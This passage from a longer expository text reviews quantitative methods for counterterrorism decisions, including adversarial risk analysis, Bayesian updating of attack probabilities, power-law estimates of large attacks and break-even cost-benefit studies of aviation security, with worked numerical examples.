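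Attackers may also misjudge technical choices. A group might pursue a weapon that it cannot make and ignore a simple one that would work. A model that assumes the group always chooses well would then direct money towards an attack that was never going to succeed. To reduce this problem, Brown and his co-authors would ask experts what resources and skills attackers have, and how much of these each option would use, instead of asking for probabilities. The model could then exclude plans beyond a group's means. They say the experts who advised DHS had explained their probability estimates in these terms. This approach deals with attackers who lack the means for an attack, but not with those who have the means and choose badly. Quantal response can represent bad choices, but it has to be fitted to observed behaviour, and there is too little of that for biological attacks.

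A harder problem is that the attackers' aims may be unknown. The 2008 committee assumed that attackers want to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise, and cited an al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that this was roughly true of that group. It acknowledged that other terrorists might have different priorities, but argued that the defender would then do better than the model predicted. The guard example supports this, because attackers with other aims cannot push the loss above 187.5.

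However, the committee's argument covers only the kind of loss in the model. A defender who minimises deaths has no such assurance about economic damage, and attackers who want to ruin an industry may cause far more of it than the analyst expected. The cautious defender in the guard example also accepts a loss of 187.5, when better knowledge of the attackers could have reduced it to about 112.5. This is one reason to treat the attackers' aims as uncertain and work out probabilities from there.

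The committee recommended *red teaming*, in which people play the part of terrorists, as a fairly cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked about their opponents. The players need to understand the attackers' culture, tactics and beliefs. They can expose a weakness or an unexpected plan, but the committee noted that red teaming does not directly show how to divide money between defences.

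Modelling a single attacker against a single defender is a further simplification. The National Academies committee used the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 to show what can happen when there are several defenders. Terrorists checked in a bag containing the bomb in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. By the committee's account, neither Frankfurt nor London inspected the bag when it was transferred, because each airport assumed someone had inspected it at the start. When security depends on everyone in a network, an airline may see little point in paying for inspections if others skip theirs. All the airlines can then end up unprotected, even though all would be better off if each had paid. A model with one defender in charge of every site omits this problem.

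The last objection is that planning for the worst attack can leave too little money for defending against smaller ones. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that would do 10,000 units of damage, and that five smaller attacks a year do 40 units each. The same money could either halve the damage from the large attack or prevent half of the small ones. The first choice prevents an average of 50 units of damage a year and the second prevents 100. A defender who follows a worst-case rule considers only the most damaging attack and so picks the first, however unlikely that attack is.

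The 2008 committee admitted that its optimisation was very conservative, but replied that protecting against the worst possible attacks is "what good management does". This is a fair defence if the large attack would do harm that a country could not recover from, or if its probability might be well above 1 per cent. Above 2 per cent, the worst-case choice in this example also has the higher average saving. An analyst can avoid the problem by modelling each kind of attacker separately and weighting the results by how often each is likely to attack. But the optimisation does not supply those frequencies, and the committee had removed them from its decision tree because they were so hard to estimate.

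## Deriving attack probabilities that change with the defence

A defender who does not know what an attacker wants may still find some aims more plausible than others. *Adversarial risk analysis* turns these judgements into a probability for each attack under each possible defence. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) presented it in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory, for use in counterterrorism and business competition. David Banks, a co-author of the smallpox study, mentions in his talk *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)* that he had served on a National Academies panel that reviewed DHS's risk methods.

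Game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows its own. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, their slides for a 2009 workshop. Their method is for advising only the defender, and it treats whatever the defender does not know about the attacker as uncertain.

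### From the attacker's problem to a probability

For each defence under consideration, the analyst goes through four steps:

1. Write down the attacker's problem: his options (including doing nothing), what each could lead to, and what he would gain or lose.
2. Put a probability distribution on everything in that problem that the defender does not know, such as how much he values a target, how likely he thinks he is to succeed, and what an attempt costs him.
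3. Draw one value from each distribution, find the option that would be best for an attacker with those values, and repeat this many times.
4. Count the share of draws in which each option came out best. That share is the estimated probability that he will choose it.

In symbols, the probability of attack a given defence d is:

p(a | d) = P( a is the option x with the largest value of Σₛ U(x, s) × P(s | d, x) )

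Here s is an outcome, such as success or failure. U(x, s) is what s is worth to the attacker, after costs, if he chooses option x, and P(s | d, x) is how likely he thinks s is, given d and x. Both change from draw to draw because the defender is unsure of them.

In the two-target example, an attack on A succeeds half the time before the defender hardens it and one time in ten afterwards. If the attacker values success there at 1,000, his expected gain from attacking A is 500 before hardening and 100 after. Any attack costs him 150. An attack on B succeeds half the time, but the defender does not know what B is worth to the attacker and considers every value from 0 to 600 equally likely.

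Before the hardening, A brings him 500 − 150 = 350. B could bring him at most 0.5 × 600 − 150 = 150, so he attacks A in every draw. After the hardening, A would lose him 50. Four draws for B's value might come out like this:

| Value of B to him | Net gain from A | Net gain from B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −50 | −90 | Do nothing |
| 280 | −50 | −10 | Do nothing |
| 410 | −50 | 55 | Attack B |
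| 590 | −50 | 145 | Attack B |

The attacker will attack B only if he values it at more than 300, which happens in half of the draws. In the other half, he attacks neither target. The hardening therefore changes the probability of an attack on A from 100 per cent to zero, and on B from zero to 50 per cent. The model produces both displacement and deterrence without experts having to estimate new attack probabilities.

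The defender may also be unsure how the attacker rates his chances of success. In an example from *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, the attacker attacks if he thinks his chance of success is above some minimum. The defender does not know this minimum but thinks low values more likely than high ones. She believes the attacker would put his chances somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent without a defence, and between 10 and 40 per cent with one. The resulting probability of an attack is 92 per cent without the defence and 43 per cent with it.

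### The defender's choice

Once each defence has its own attack probabilities, the defender picks the one with the smallest total of expected loss and cost:

min over d of [ cost of d + Σₐ p(a | d) × L(d, a) ]

Suppose that hardening either target costs 180 units and cuts the success rate there to 10 per cent. As before, the defender loses 1,000 if an attack succeeds at A and 600 if one succeeds at B. The last column assumes an attacker who always does the most damage he can, regardless of his own costs.

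| Defence | What the attacker does | Expected loss | Loss plus cost | Loss plus cost, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attacks A | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Harden A | Attacks B half the time | 150 | 330 | 480 |
| Harden B | Attacks A | 500 | 680 | 680 |
| Harden both | Nothing | 0 | 360 | 460 |

Hardening A alone is better under adversarial risk analysis, while hardening both A and B is better under the worst-case rule. The results differ because the worst-case rule assumes that the attacker never gives up. If the attacker is more than 60 per cent likely to move to B once A is hardened, hardening both is better under either method.

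The attacker may not weigh gains and costs this way. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) calls doubt about how an opponent makes decisions *concept uncertainty*, and distinguishes it from doubt about his aims or about chance events. An analyst can include it by assigning a probability to each of several kinds of attacker. If there is a 20 per cent chance that he attacks A out of habit, whatever the defences, then after the hardening the probability of an attack is 20 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. The expected loss is 140, slightly below the original 150, because attacks on A now mostly fail.

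### A firm and its competitor

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira et al., 2019) applies the method to a Spanish document-management firm with 60 staff and 90 computers. The paper simplifies the case and disguises its data for confidentiality. The firm could suffer a fire, computer viruses or a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which its only competitor might hire a network of infected computers to flood its website with traffic. The firm could choose among 40 combinations of fire protection, a firewall, staff training and DDoS protection, and among several kinds of insurance.

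The competitor sees the DDoS protection and then decides how many attacks to attempt, from 0 to 30. Each one that gets through takes the site down for about four hours. The firm would lose all its customers, worth €1.5 million in profits, to the competitor after five to eight days of downtime in total. Each attempt costs €792 and has a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing the competitor, which would then lose about €2.4 million. The researchers put distributions around most of these figures and solved the competitor's problem 1,000 times for each level of protection. The averages below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

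| DDoS protection (traffic it can absorb) | Cost | Chance of any attack | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100% | 28 |
| 2 gigabits per second | €2,400 | 100% | 28 |
| 5 gigabits per second | €3,600 | 100% | 27 |
| 10 gigabits per second | €4,800 | 100% | 21 |
| 1,000 gigabits per second | €12,000 | 0% | 0 |

The cheapest protection does not deter the competitor at all, and only the most expensive stops it from attempting an attack. An analyst who assumed that each extra euro reduced attacks by the same amount would miss this.

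The best choice for the firm was the strongest DDoS protection with a firewall, fire protection and comprehensive insurance. It scored 0.9954 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.8242 for the worst option. By the paper's formula, the best option is equivalent to a guaranteed cost of about €20,000, and the worst to about €825,000. Switching to a cheaper kind of insurance lowered the top score only to 0.9950, a difference of less than €2,000. The case for strong DDoS protection is therefore much firmer than the case for choosing comprehensive insurance over the cheaper kind.

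The 21 attempts against 10-gigabit protection look odd because, on the paper's basic figures, they would lose the competitor money on average. Only about 3 per cent would get through, so the average gain per attempt would be roughly €1,200. Launching an attempt would cost €792, and the risk of exposure would add nearly €4,900 to that cost. The competitor in the model presumably attacks anyway because Rios Insua and colleagues assumed that it strongly favours gambles. They offer no evidence for this assumption, and a different one could make the cheaper protection look much better.

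### Learning from attempts

The National Research Council wanted estimates of threat to change with time as well as with the defence. Suppose that a year after hardening A, the defender is still unsure how the attacker responds. He may be a switcher, with a 40 per cent chance of making an attempt on B within a year, or a quitter, with a 5 per cent chance. The defender starts with even odds, so the chance of an attempt in the coming year is 22.5 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that he is a switcher after a year with an attempt and after a year without one:

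After an attempt: (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89

After no attempt: (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39

The chance of an attempt is then 36 per cent in the year after an attempt and 19 per cent in the year after a quiet year. A quiet year changes the estimate less than an attempt does because a switcher is quiet 60 per cent of the time. It would take between four and five quiet years to cancel the effect of one attempt.

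An attempt can also help the defender predict responses to a defence that nobody has tried yet. In the two-target example, an attack on B after the hardening of A implies that the attacker values B at more than 300. If the defender then cut the success rate at B from 50 to 30 per cent, the attacker would still attack B if he valued it at more than 500. The attempt raises the chance of this from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3. A count of past attacks could not give either figure, since none of them took place under the new defence. But the inference assumes that the attacker chose well. If he attacked B on impulse, the defender has learned little about what he values.

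These calculations also assume that an attacker's type never changes. The National Research Council warned that the frequency of terrorist threats changes quickly, as terrorists react to defences and to political conditions. One way to allow for this is to give the attacker a chance of changing type each year. If a switcher has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a quitter, and a quitter has the same chance of becoming a switcher, the 89 per cent falls to 73 per cent after a year, before the defender considers any new evidence. After five years without news of the attacker, it falls to 53 per cent, almost back to even odds.

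Analysts can also give old records less weight. Ríos Insua and colleagues describe a standard rule for updating an uncertain probability. The analyst starts with a beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean α ÷ (α + β). If an event happens z times in y opportunities, the parameters become α + z and β + y − z. They apply the rule to the attacker's beliefs, but it works equally well for attack attempts.

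If a site had an attempted break-in every year for eight years, then put up a fence and had none for two years, the rule starting with α = β = 1 gives a 9 ÷ 12 = 75 per cent chance of an attempt next year. That is far too high if the fence deters attempts. Halving the weight of each year's record with every year that passes lowers the estimate to 37 per cent, and discarding the records from before the fence lowers it to 25 per cent.

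Discounting old data faster makes the estimate respond sooner to change, but bases it on less evidence. When the weights halve every year, even a century of records counts for no more than two years of fresh data, so a single unusual year can change the estimate a lot. The right discount rate depends on how often attackers change, which the defender usually has to guess.

*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) extends this kind of learning to longer series of decisions. It considers a convoy choosing a route through a city during an insurgency. The convoy does not know the costs and payoffs of the roads or what type of opponent it faces, and it starts with a probability for each type. Using adversarial risk analysis gave the convoy an advantage in a designed experiment that compared the effects of four factors. However, the opponent in this version knows all the costs and payoffs, and the paper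 leaves opponents who must learn them to future work.

### What he thinks the defender will do

So far the attacker has seen the defence before acting, as in a Stackelberg game. If a guard's position is hidden, he has to predict it. A good prediction depends on what he thinks the defender expects him to do, which depends on what the defender thinks the attacker expects, and so on without end.

Analysts often sort people by how many steps ahead they reason to handle this regress. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) gives the usual definitions. A level-0 player does not reason about the opponent, a level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0, and a level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1.

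In the earlier guard example, an unguarded attack causes a loss of 500 at A and 300 at B. A level-0 attacker chooses A, the richer target. A level-1 defender therefore guards A, and a level-2 attacker expects this and chooses B. A level-3 defender guards B, so a level-4 attacker returns to A. However many levels are added, the predicted target keeps switching between A and B.

Banks and colleagues cite empirical studies in which people rarely reasoned beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. An analyst can therefore put probabilities on the first few levels and ignore the rest, although a group that plans for months may reason further than these studies suggest. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the attacker is at level 0 and a 40 per cent chance that he is at level 2, guarding A leaves an expected loss of 0.4 × 300 = 120, and guarding B leaves 0.6 × 500 = 300.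 Guarding A remains the better choice until the chance of a level-2 attacker passes 62.5 per cent, so the defender needs only a rough idea of how many levels the attacker reasons through.

Alternatively, the analyst can stop when there is no more information to use. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which concerns people who alter data to get it past an automatic classifier, suggests using a *non-informative prior* at that point, which is a distribution chosen to favour no possibility over another. For the hidden guard, the analyst could assume that the attacker thinks both positions equally likely. The attacker would then expect to do 250 units of damage at A and 150 at B, and would choose A.

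Each further level also gives the analyst more to estimate. To predict an attacker who has to guess the defence, the analyst needs three distributions, one each for the attacker's values, his beliefs about outcomes and his beliefs about what the defender will do. If the analyst derives the third from a model of the defender as the attacker sees her, three more distributions replace it, making five in all. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that every version of the method takes significant effort.

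### Where the distributions come from

DHS objected that the 2008 committee's models rest on guesses about attackers, and the same objection applies here. If the range for B's value to the attacker were 0 to 400 instead of 0 to 600, the chance that he attacks B after A is hardened would be 25 per cent. If it were 200 to 800, the chance would be 83 per cent, and hardening both targets would be better than hardening A alone. The defender therefore needs some basis for choosing between these ranges before he can choose between the defences.

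Some of the inputs are easier to find than an attack probability, though. The €792 for a DDoS attempt came from a published estimate of what it costs to hire infected computers by the hour. If the attacker has much the same technical information as the defender, the analyst can start from the defender's own estimate of the chance of success and add some uncertainty around it. Ríos Insua and colleagues describe a technique by Wang and Bier for estimating the attacker's aims, which asks experts only to rank the attacker's options and then looks for sets of weights on the attacker's goals that would explain the rankings.

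The method also allows direct estimates. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which applies it to people who attack an organisation from within, lets the defender either estimate the attack probability from experience or derive it from the attacker's problem.

Ríos Insua and colleagues claimed that the derived probabilities are more precise than direct ones, but their simulation does not show this. The variance of the derived estimates was about 0.00002, compared with about 0.06 for direct ones. Each derived estimate was an average over 10,000 draws from the same distributions, and the variance of such an average is (2/3 × 1/3) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.00002. The lower figure therefore measures only how much the simulation varies from one run to the next, and more draws would reduce it without adding any information about attackers.

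They said that behavioural experiments would follow, and Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) reported one in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*. In April 2019, they asked 96 people to forecast three decisions over the next 30 days: whether Theresa May would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. Participants first estimated the probability of each action directly, then estimated the person's real chance of success and the lowest chance at which he or she would act. The researchers calculated further forecasts from the last two estimates.

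They judged the forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Assuming that people certainly act whenever their chance of success exceeds the minimum gave worse scores than the direct forecasts. Three other rules, under which a bigger gap between that chance and the minimum made action more likely but not certain, gave better scores. Even so, about half of the calculated forecasts scored worse than 0.25.

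Gomez and colleagues did better, scoring 0.194, when they averaged the calculated forecasts of only the participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions. Averaging often improves forecasts by itself, so the method may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment modestly supports splitting up the question, but it covered only three events, and its participants were members of the public forecasting celebrities' decisions, not security experts forecasting attacks.

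Other research gives less reason to trust people's ability to think like an opponent. In *Role Thinking*, researchers asked people to imagine themselves as each side in nine real conflicts and predict the sides' decisions. Naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers classed as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time and other students 33 per cent, while guessing would have scored 28 per cent. Direct expert forecasts are not obviously better. Green, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, found that experts' unaided forecasts for eight conflicts were little better than novices' forecasts, and that neither were much better than guesses. Green (2017) also found that game theorists did no better than students, with 31 per cent of their forecasts right compared with 32 per cent.

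In *Role Thinking*, groups of students who acted out the conflicts with one another reached the same decisions as the real parties 60 per cent of the time. Acting seems to reveal pressures that a person thinking alone overlooks. A defender could use such exercises to check the attacker's problem before running a simulation, though the conflicts in these studies were not covert attacks.

### Options nobody listed

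Taking more draws can't produce an attack that the analyst left out of the attacker's problem. In the cybersecurity study, the competitor can only launch DDoS attacks or do nothing, so the strongest protection reduces the chance of an attack to zero. That zero applies only to DDoS attacks, and the competitor could still attack in another way. Rios Insua and colleagues list insiders and abuse of access privileges among the threats they did not model, and mention that attackers often try other methods when a DDoS attack fails. The National Research Council similarly described terrorism as an open system because almost anyone can take part and can use things in ways their designers never intended, as the September 11 hijackers used aircraft.

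Leaving out one of the attacker's options can reverse the advice. Suppose that in the two-target example he could also bribe an employee, for a net gain of 50 to him and a loss of 400 to the defender. Before A is hardened, he would ignore this option, because attacking A brings him 350. Afterwards, he would attack B only if he valued it at more than 400, which has a probability of 1 in 3, and would otherwise offer the bribe instead of giving up. The expected loss is then 1/3 × 300 + 2/3 × 400, or about 367, rather than the 150 calculated without the bribe. Adding the 180 units spent on hardening A brings the total to 547, which is worse than the 500 from doing nothing.

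Red teams and records of attacks elsewhere can add to the list of options. The analyst can also include an option called "other", as Kaplan and Garrick do at the end of their list of scenarios, and calculate how harmful it would have to be to change the decision. If the unlisted option is worth 50 to the attacker, hardening A is better than doing nothing only if that option would do less than 330 of harm to the defender. The defender may be able to judge whether anything on the premises could do that much damage, even without knowing what the attacker has thought of.

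## Checking estimates of rare attacks, and deciding without them

None of the methods described so far has a record of predicting catastrophic attacks, because there have been so few to predict. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, told the Department of Defense in *Rare Events* (2009) that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not occurred. Validating a model means checking its outputs against what happens in the world. The group added that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon".

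The JASON group argued that the predictions of models of human behaviour should be tested even if that behaviour is highly random, because scientists also test the many models that predict only probabilities. It advised researchers to work on smaller, well-defined pieces of the problem. For example, a government can test whether rewarding the families of people who renounce terrorism makes those people less likely to return to it after their release, whereas "How can we end terrorism?" is too broad a question for any answer to be tested.

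A defender can check individual branches of an event tree in the same way, for instance by asking people playing the attackers whether they noticed the cameras, but such tests can't show that the tree has the right branches.

### What a quiet record can rule out

Even a record with no attacks can count against an estimate if the estimate is high enough. If the chance of an attack were 30 per cent a year, the probability of ten years without one would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so an analyst who had predicted 30 per cent should have doubts. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, the probability would be 90 per cent, and the analyst would learn almost nothing from those ten years. It would take about 300 years without an attack for the probability to fall to 5 per cent, a common statistical threshold for rejecting an estimate, and attackers, weapons and defences would not stay the same for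 that long.

Estimates of fraud are easier to check than estimates of rare attacks because fraud is so frequent. Suppose one analyst expects 1 per cent of a bank's payments to be fraudulent and another expects 0.1 per cent. If the bank handles 100,000 payments a day, the first analyst expects 1,000 frauds a day and the second expects 100, so a single day's confirmed cases would show which of them is closer. The bank can also test how fraudsters respond to a defence by applying a new check to a randomly chosen half of its customers and seeing whether fraud against the other half rises.

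Such a test must use data from after the forecast. If a security firm trains a malware detector on files collected up to June, it should test the detector on July's files, since criminals will have changed their methods by then. Testing it on a random sample of the older files would overstate how well it detects new malware. JASON warned that test data give an unbiased result only once. Researchers who see a poor score, adjust the model and test it again on the same data have in effect used those data to build it.

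The results also need to include the failures. A model that is right 1 per cent of the time will probably get one or two of a hundred predictions right, and its designers may publish only those.

### Scoring experts

People who score forecasts usually look at calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Someone who gives every event the same average rate can be calibrated but useless, so forecasters also need *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The Brier score, the squared error that Gomez and colleagues used in their experiment, rewards both.

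For rare events, the Brier score hardly separates good forecasts from bad ones. If there is one attack in a century, a forecaster who said 1 per cent every year would have an average score of 0.00990, and one who said 0.1 per cent would score 0.00998. The second forecaster's figure was ten times too low, but the score is less than 1 per cent worse. The logarithmic score adds up −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened each year. It penalises the second forecaster more heavily, with a total of 7.0 compared with 5.6. Both comparisons require a century of outcomes.

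A good record on common events shows that a forecaster can weigh evidence and avoid overconfidence, but these skills may not carry over to rare attacks. Someone can be well calibrated on events with probabilities between 20 and 80 per cent without being able to tell a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 1,000 risk. Forecasters improve on common events partly because they keep finding out when they were wrong, which doesn't happen with catastrophes. Rare attacks may also have different causes from common ones, so knowing how often small groups carry out shootings may not help to predict whether one will build a biological weapon. The same doubts apply to experts' forecasts of AI misuse.

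### Totals and single choices

It may still be possible to estimate the risk of rare attacks, because many unpredictable choices can add up to a predictable pattern. A country's birth rate changes slowly, for example, even though nobody can say when a particular couple will have a child. JASON suggested that researchers might treat catastrophic attacks as the extreme end of a range that includes many smaller ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes. In southern California, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each additional point on the Richter scale, and seismologists use this pattern to help estimate the risk of large ones.

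Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this idea to 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They wanted to know how surprising an attack as large as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people in their data, was in the light of all the others. They removed that attack from the record and fitted curves to the sizes of the more severe ones, usually those with at least ten deaths. One of the curves was a power law:

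P(x deaths) ∝ x^(−α), with α of about 2.4

Under this curve, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. Each deadly attack then has about a 0.0027 per cent chance of killing 2,749 people or more. The chance that at least one of the 13,274 does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 30 per cent

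To measure the uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard drew 13,274 attacks at random from the record, allowing repeats, fitted the curve again and recalculated the probability. They did this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results to set a 90 per cent interval. They also tried two other curves that fit the data about as well, and a version of the power law with the start of the "severe" range set by computer. Finally, they forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021 for three possible rates of deadly attacks.

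| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Forecast at 400 attacks a year | Forecast at 2,000 a year | Forecast at 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, from 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Power law, starting point fitted | 35% | 18–67% | – | – | – |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

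Clauset and Woodard summarised the historical estimate as 11–35 per cent, but that range covers only the central figures, and the intervals around them run from 6 to 67 per cent. When they fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon, the central estimate rose to 56 per cent. These figures support their main conclusion, that an attack of this size was not a freak event, but they vary too widely to base a budget on. The method also extrapolates a long way, since the largest attack left in the data killed about 500 people.

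Waiting to see what happens would do little to show which curve is right. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of a decade without another such attack is 54 per cent under the power law and 81 per cent under the log-normal curve, so such a decade would favour the log-normal curve by only 1.5 to 1.

The total number of attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least ten people stayed roughly constant, at about 8 per cent. JASON's calculation, from an earlier version of the same research, assumed about 240 deadly attacks a year and gave a 7 per cent chance of another attack on this scale within a decade. Clauset and Woodard's power law gives almost exactly the same figure at that rate. The gap between 7 and 46 per cent therefore comes from the assumed number of attacks, which cannot be estimated from the size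 curve.

Clauset and Woodard treat each attack's size as an independent draw from a distribution that doesn't change. They acknowledge that this is unlikely to hold in the long term and that their method leaves out efforts at prevention. Past defences did affect the record, so the estimates describe a world in which defenders and attackers go on adapting to each other much as they did before. The method can't estimate what a new defence would achieve. A new kind of weapon could also change the distribution. JASON pointed out that a curve fitted to past attacks may greatly understate the probability of a very destructive type of attack that has not happened yet, and gave terrorist use of a nuclear weapon as a possible example.

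Reviewers in the published *Discussion* of the paper (2014) questioned whether anyone should predict rare events from history alone. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard admitted that the regularity was a puzzle when single attacks depend so much on circumstance. Displacement may partly explain it. If a guard at one embassy sends attackers to another, the estimates for both embassies are wrong but the worldwide total is unchanged. The total is therefore easier to predict than the risk at each embassy, but it is less useful for deciding where to put the guard.

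### Insurers and disagreements about threat

Insurers have to price terrorism risk whether or not anyone can validate the estimates. Risk Management Solutions (RMS) built a model for them that covers a range of attacks, including those that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in losses. It contains thousands of detailed estimates of what particular attacks would do to people and buildings. Engineers can base many of these on weapons tests and studies of natural disasters. Estimates of how often attacks will happen have no such basis and rest largely on expert judgement. Users can choose a standard, enhanced or reduced outlook for the threat.

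In 2005, RAND used the model to estimate how terrorism risk was divided among the American cities that received a federal security grant. Because the three outlooks gave different answers, the researchers looked for a set of shares that would avoid large mistakes under any of them. They chose the shares, sᵢ, that minimised the total squared underestimate:

Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, rᵢⱼ − sᵢ)², where the shares sᵢ add up to 100 per cent

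Here rᵢⱼ is city i's share of the risk under outlook j. Overestimating one city's share does no harm in itself, but it leaves less for the others. An invented example with three cities and two outlooks shows the effect.

| City | Share under outlook 1 | Share under outlook 2 | Plain average | Share under RAND's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 40% | 60% | 64% |
| Y | 10% | 50% | 30% | 34% |
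| Z | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2% |

Both outlooks give city Z 10 per cent, but the rule cuts its share to 2 per cent to protect X and Y against their worst cases. This trade-off is reasonable if large underestimates are much worse than small ones, which the residents of Z might dispute.

RAND compared its combined shares with simpler measures by simulating many versions of the "true" risk. The combined shares produced the smallest underestimates, and population weighted by density did nearly as well. Population alone was not much better than choosing shares at random, though it was reportedly the most heavily weighted factor in the grant programme's formula. But RAND generated the simulated truth by varying the RMS estimates by up to a factor of ten, so the test shows how well each measure works when those estimates are wrong, not whether the RMS model is right. RMS was also a partner in the RAND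 centre that carried out the study.

### How likely an attack would have to be

An analyst who distrusts every estimate of attack probability can turn the question round. *Break-even analysis* calculates how likely an attack would have to be for a defence to be worth its cost. Suppose that a successful attack would cost 2 billion and that a defence costing 10 million a year would halve this loss. The defence pays for itself if:

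p × 0.5 × 2 billion > 10 million

This is true when p, the yearly probability of an attack without the defence, is above 1 per cent. Officials then only have to decide whether p is above or below 1 per cent. If every estimate is at least 5 per cent, they don't need to choose between them.

Displacement raises the threshold. In the earlier notation, D is the share of prevented attacks that move elsewhere and h is the harm each does compared with an original attack. The general formula for the threshold is:

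p = cost ÷ [reduction × loss × (1 − D × h)]

If half of the loss avoided reappears at other targets, D × h is 0.5 and the threshold doubles to 2 per cent. When D × h is 0.8, the threshold is 5 per cent, and when it is 1, the defence is not worth its cost at any probability. Deterrence lowers the threshold. If the defence also deters half of the attackers from attacking any target, it removes 75 per cent of the expected loss, and the threshold falls to about 0.7 per cent.

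*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) used the method to compare three security measures against a repeat of the September 11 hijackings. Its calculation uses the probability of an attack that would succeed without the measure.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Second barrier in front of the cockpit door | $13.5 million | 1 attack in 200 years |
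| Armed pilots | about $22 million | 1 attack in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | more than 2 attacks a year |

The thresholds for barriers and air marshals differ by a factor of more than 400, so the case for preferring barriers holds even if the inputs contain large errors. Stewart and Mueller proposed fitting barriers to all American airliners, doubling spending on armed pilots and cutting the air marshals' budget by three-quarters. Their calculation covers only one kind of attack and assumes that the layers of security fail independently.

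They responded to the objection about adaptive attackers by arguing that many terrorists are neither very intelligent nor very adaptable, and that their choice of target is effectively random to anyone trying to predict it. They cite interviews and court records that support the first point. The second does not answer the objection, because attackers may avoid guarded targets even if a defender cannot predict which target they will choose. Mueller himself argued in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* that attackers can turn from a protected target to an unprotected one of similar importance, and concluded that protecting targets makes sense only in a limited number of cases.

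Government analysts have used break-even analysis when they had no better method. When the United States planned to require more documents from people entering by land, RAND found the data on benefits inadequate for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so it instead combined a break-even calculation with a probabilistic terrorism model.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied the method to the whole increase in American domestic counterterrorism spending after 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assumed that this money halved the risk. For the spending to be justified, there would have to be 300 attacks a year on the scale of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing without any security measures, or three on the scale of September 11 every four years. They thought this implausible. The FBI's counterterrorism work was easier to justify, because it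 cost $3 billion a year and, if it removed 90 per cent of the risk, would break even with one attack like September 11 every 60 years.

To judge what was plausible, Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases since 2001 in which Islamist terrorists had planned or carried out violence in the United States, with 19 deaths in twelve years. All of these cases arose with the defences in place, so the count cannot directly show how many there would have been without them. They answered that most of the plotters were incapable of serious damage, and that few plots appeared even in the months after September 11, before the new measures took effect.

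Mueller and Stewart's conclusion is less secure for the largest attacks. They estimate that a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Station in New York would cost $5 trillion. If so, one such attack every 33 years would justify the $75 billion in spending. They consider a nuclear attack very unlikely, and they may be right, but the case against the spending depends partly on a probability that nobody can check.

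### Missile jammers for airliners

Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan (2006), in *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?*, examined a single defence in more detail. The equipment detects a heat-seeking missile and jams its guidance. They drew a decision tree with the following starting values for the next ten years:

- There is a 50 per cent chance that someone attempts an attack. A missile hits 80 per cent of the time, and a hit brings down the aircraft 25 per cent of the time.
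- A crash costs the economy $100 billion, a hit with a safe landing $25 billion and a miss $10 billion, because even a miss would frighten passengers.
- The equipment costs $10 billion, plus $1 billion for false alarms. It diverts 80 per cent of the missiles that would have hit, and deters half of the attackers.

With the value of the lives and the aircraft included, an attempt costs about $37.2 billion on average without the equipment and $15.4 billion with it. The expected total is about $19 billion without the equipment and $15 billion with it, so the equipment is worth buying on these values. It breaks even when:

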